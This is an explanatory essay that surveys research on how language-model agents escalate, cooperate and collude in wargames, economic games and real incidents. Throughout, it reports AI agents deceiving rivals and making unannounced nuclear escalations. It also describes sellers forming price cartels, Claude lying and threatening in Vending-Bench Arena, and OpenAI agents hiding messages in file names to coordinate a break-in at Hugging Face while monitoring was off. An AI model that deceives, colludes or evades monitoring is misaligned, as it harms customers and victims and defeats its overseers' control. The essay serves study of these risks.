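In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

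By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, though this may be a little high because the count seems to include threats that rank above tactical use on the list. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, but no model ever made a concession, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In two of those eight, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. Both times, a random accident built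 into the game made the attack larger than GPT-5.2 had chosen.

The rules encouraged escalation because whichever side acted more forcefully gained territory and, apart from mutual destruction, one side's gain was always the other's loss. One prompt told leaders that success required "decisive nuclear action". In every game about a rising power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, but in one of its explanations Claude cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The games with deadlines also had more alarming prompts, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2's behaviour changed.

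Payne's results are therefore weak evidence of whether models would find a deal that both sides prefer to war, because the game offered hardly any such deals. They are better evidence of what models do when their instructions reward force. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns, but even under such instructions GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself in a dispute over alliances without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

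An earlier experiment also found escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model play all eight nations in a 14-day simulation. They tested five models in three starting scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five models showed some escalation, most of them even from a peaceful start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

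A small change to a model's instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small Mistral model. They asked it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Over ten runs, the average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about two in every three simulations to none. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what its owner tells it, and an owner could probably make an agent aggressive just as easily.

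Some of the escalation may come from the scenarios themselves. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same crises and lists of actions that groups of MBA students had used. They compared 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. All six models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models emphasised stability and cooperation when explaining their choices, so their explanations were a poor guide to their actions. Two rounds are too few to show where the escalation would have stopped.

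Models recommend nuclear weapons much less often when they only give advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to variants of 151 scenarios. In crises where escalation was an option, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

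Payne's results differ partly because he counted games instead of individual answers. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about a quarter of 16-turn games, which is roughly the average length of his games. That is still far below the share he found, and his rules and prompts probably explain much of the remaining gap. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

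### Dilemmas, contracts and cartels

Games with fixed payoffs make cooperation easier to measure. In early studies, some models were quite cooperative. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes one in which Llama 3 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and was more inclined to cooperate than people are. Payne also reports on a 2025 tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did very badly against hostile opponents, while Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated.

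*CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of encouraging AI models to cooperate. In two of the games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B often betrayed the other player in the first round even when the game was repeated, which should encourage cooperation. Information about the past could also reduce cooperation, since models cooperated less with a player that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

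Contracts worked better. Models proposed agreements and voted on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get every player to cooperate. In a game about trust, however, most models succeeded only 50–67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude. The rules of such games enforce the contracts, but rival AIs might have nobody to enforce their agreements.

Agents can also coordinate through their actions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents placed bids in runs of ten rounds and gradually lowered them until they reached the outcome with the largest combined gain. But their prompt included instructions to signal goodwill with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.

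Anthropic set up markets with three to eight AI sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, and the sellers colluded without being taught how. In the first round, one warned the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without a private channel, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers avoided a costly conflict by the same reasoning that should prevent a war, but their customers would have paid higher prices.

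Cooperation failed badly when agents had to share a limited resource and couldn't coordinate. Anthropic asked agents to submit jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time, and they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Similar agents can also make the same mistake together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, even though they could talk to each other. Two copies of a model playing Chicken might both refuse to swerve.

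Training can make agents more aggressive. In Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between simulated vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic blamed this on training for business and for resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. It is therefore difficult for developers to make agents that rivals can't exploit but that don't start fights.

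### Incidents outside the laboratory

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 in which agents of different owners fought each other. The best-known incidents involve cooperation instead.

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. According to The News International's *700 OpenAI agents secretly teamed up to hack rival* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a covert channel and about 700 had used it to attack. Anderson explains that they hid messages in file names and shared methods of breaking in. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the agents were less restrained than ordinary products.

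Anderson fears that future groups of this kind will have more ambitious goals, because an agent is most likely to seek help when it can't reach its goal alone. He calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed, since the agents' goal never grew beyond getting their answers. He also doesn't know of any agent that tried to stop or report the others.

In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a Google model whose task was to attack a fictional company breached outside companies three times in May, though none of the victims were other AIs.

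The closest thing to a real fight is behaviour that Anthropic saw in actual use, which inspired the test with three programming languages. Anthropic doesn't say who owned the agents or what harm they did. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week live test with 20 researchers, agents with email accounts obeyed people who didn't own them and passed libellous claims to other agents, which looks more like gullibility than hostility.

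The lack of documented conflicts between AI agents is only weak evidence that they are peaceful. Systems of many independent agents are still new, so agents with different owners have had few chances to come into conflict.

Whether AIs take the same side may depend more on sharing a task than on sharing a model. In the Hugging Face attack, agents with similar tasks joined forces, while in Anthropic's test, copies of the same model with different tasks fought. But agents that share a model could still go wrong together, so Anderson wants companies to use a different model, ideally from a different family, to monitor them. Drexler's proposal for preventing collusion relies on similar differences.

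### Which causes of conflict have appeared so far

Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that can cause problems in groups of AIs, including hidden information, a lack of trust and the pressures of training. Today's models have shown some of the causes of conflict that these conditions produce, though mostly in tests.

| Cause of conflict | Seen in present models? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
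| Users with incompatible aims | Yes, in tests | Sabotage over programming languages |
| Competition for a shared resource | Yes, in tests | The flooded job system |
| Deception and misjudgement | Yes, in tests | Unannounced escalation in nuclear games |
| Training to resist or beat rivals | Yes, in one company's models | Vending-Bench Arena |
| Fear of a rival's growing power | Yes, when the prompt suggests it | Nuclear games about rising powers |
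| Binding commitments that clash | No | None |
| Lasting goals that nobody assigned | Not in these tests | None |

Newer models may be harder to deceive. Anthropic had models make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making about 85% of its decisions correctly, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. Being harder to deceive could prevent some wars that would otherwise start with a successful bluff, but models that understand lies better may also be better at lying.

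The lack of evidence about lasting goals matters most for predictions of war between AIs. In these experiments, the models acted on goals given in prompts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) argues that such behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals". The tests are therefore better evidence about AIs that fight for their owners than about AIs that fight for their own goals. An AI with lasting goals might prepare for months and reject a truce that kept it from achieving them. It would also have more to lose from a war, so it could be more or less aggressive than today's models.

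Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. A model playing the leader of "State Alpha" can easily work out that no real city is in danger, and may escalate as freely as a person playing a board game. A model that thinks its developer is watching might be unusually peaceful. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences, but the models may not have believed this. The programming test looked more like ordinary work, and one Mythos Preview agent worried that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues".

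A better test would pit models from different companies against each other, with real owners whose interests conflict. The agents could make deals that leave every side better off, but each could profit later by breaking its promise. Bargaining theory predicts that peace is most likely to fail under those conditions, which experiments have barely tested so far.
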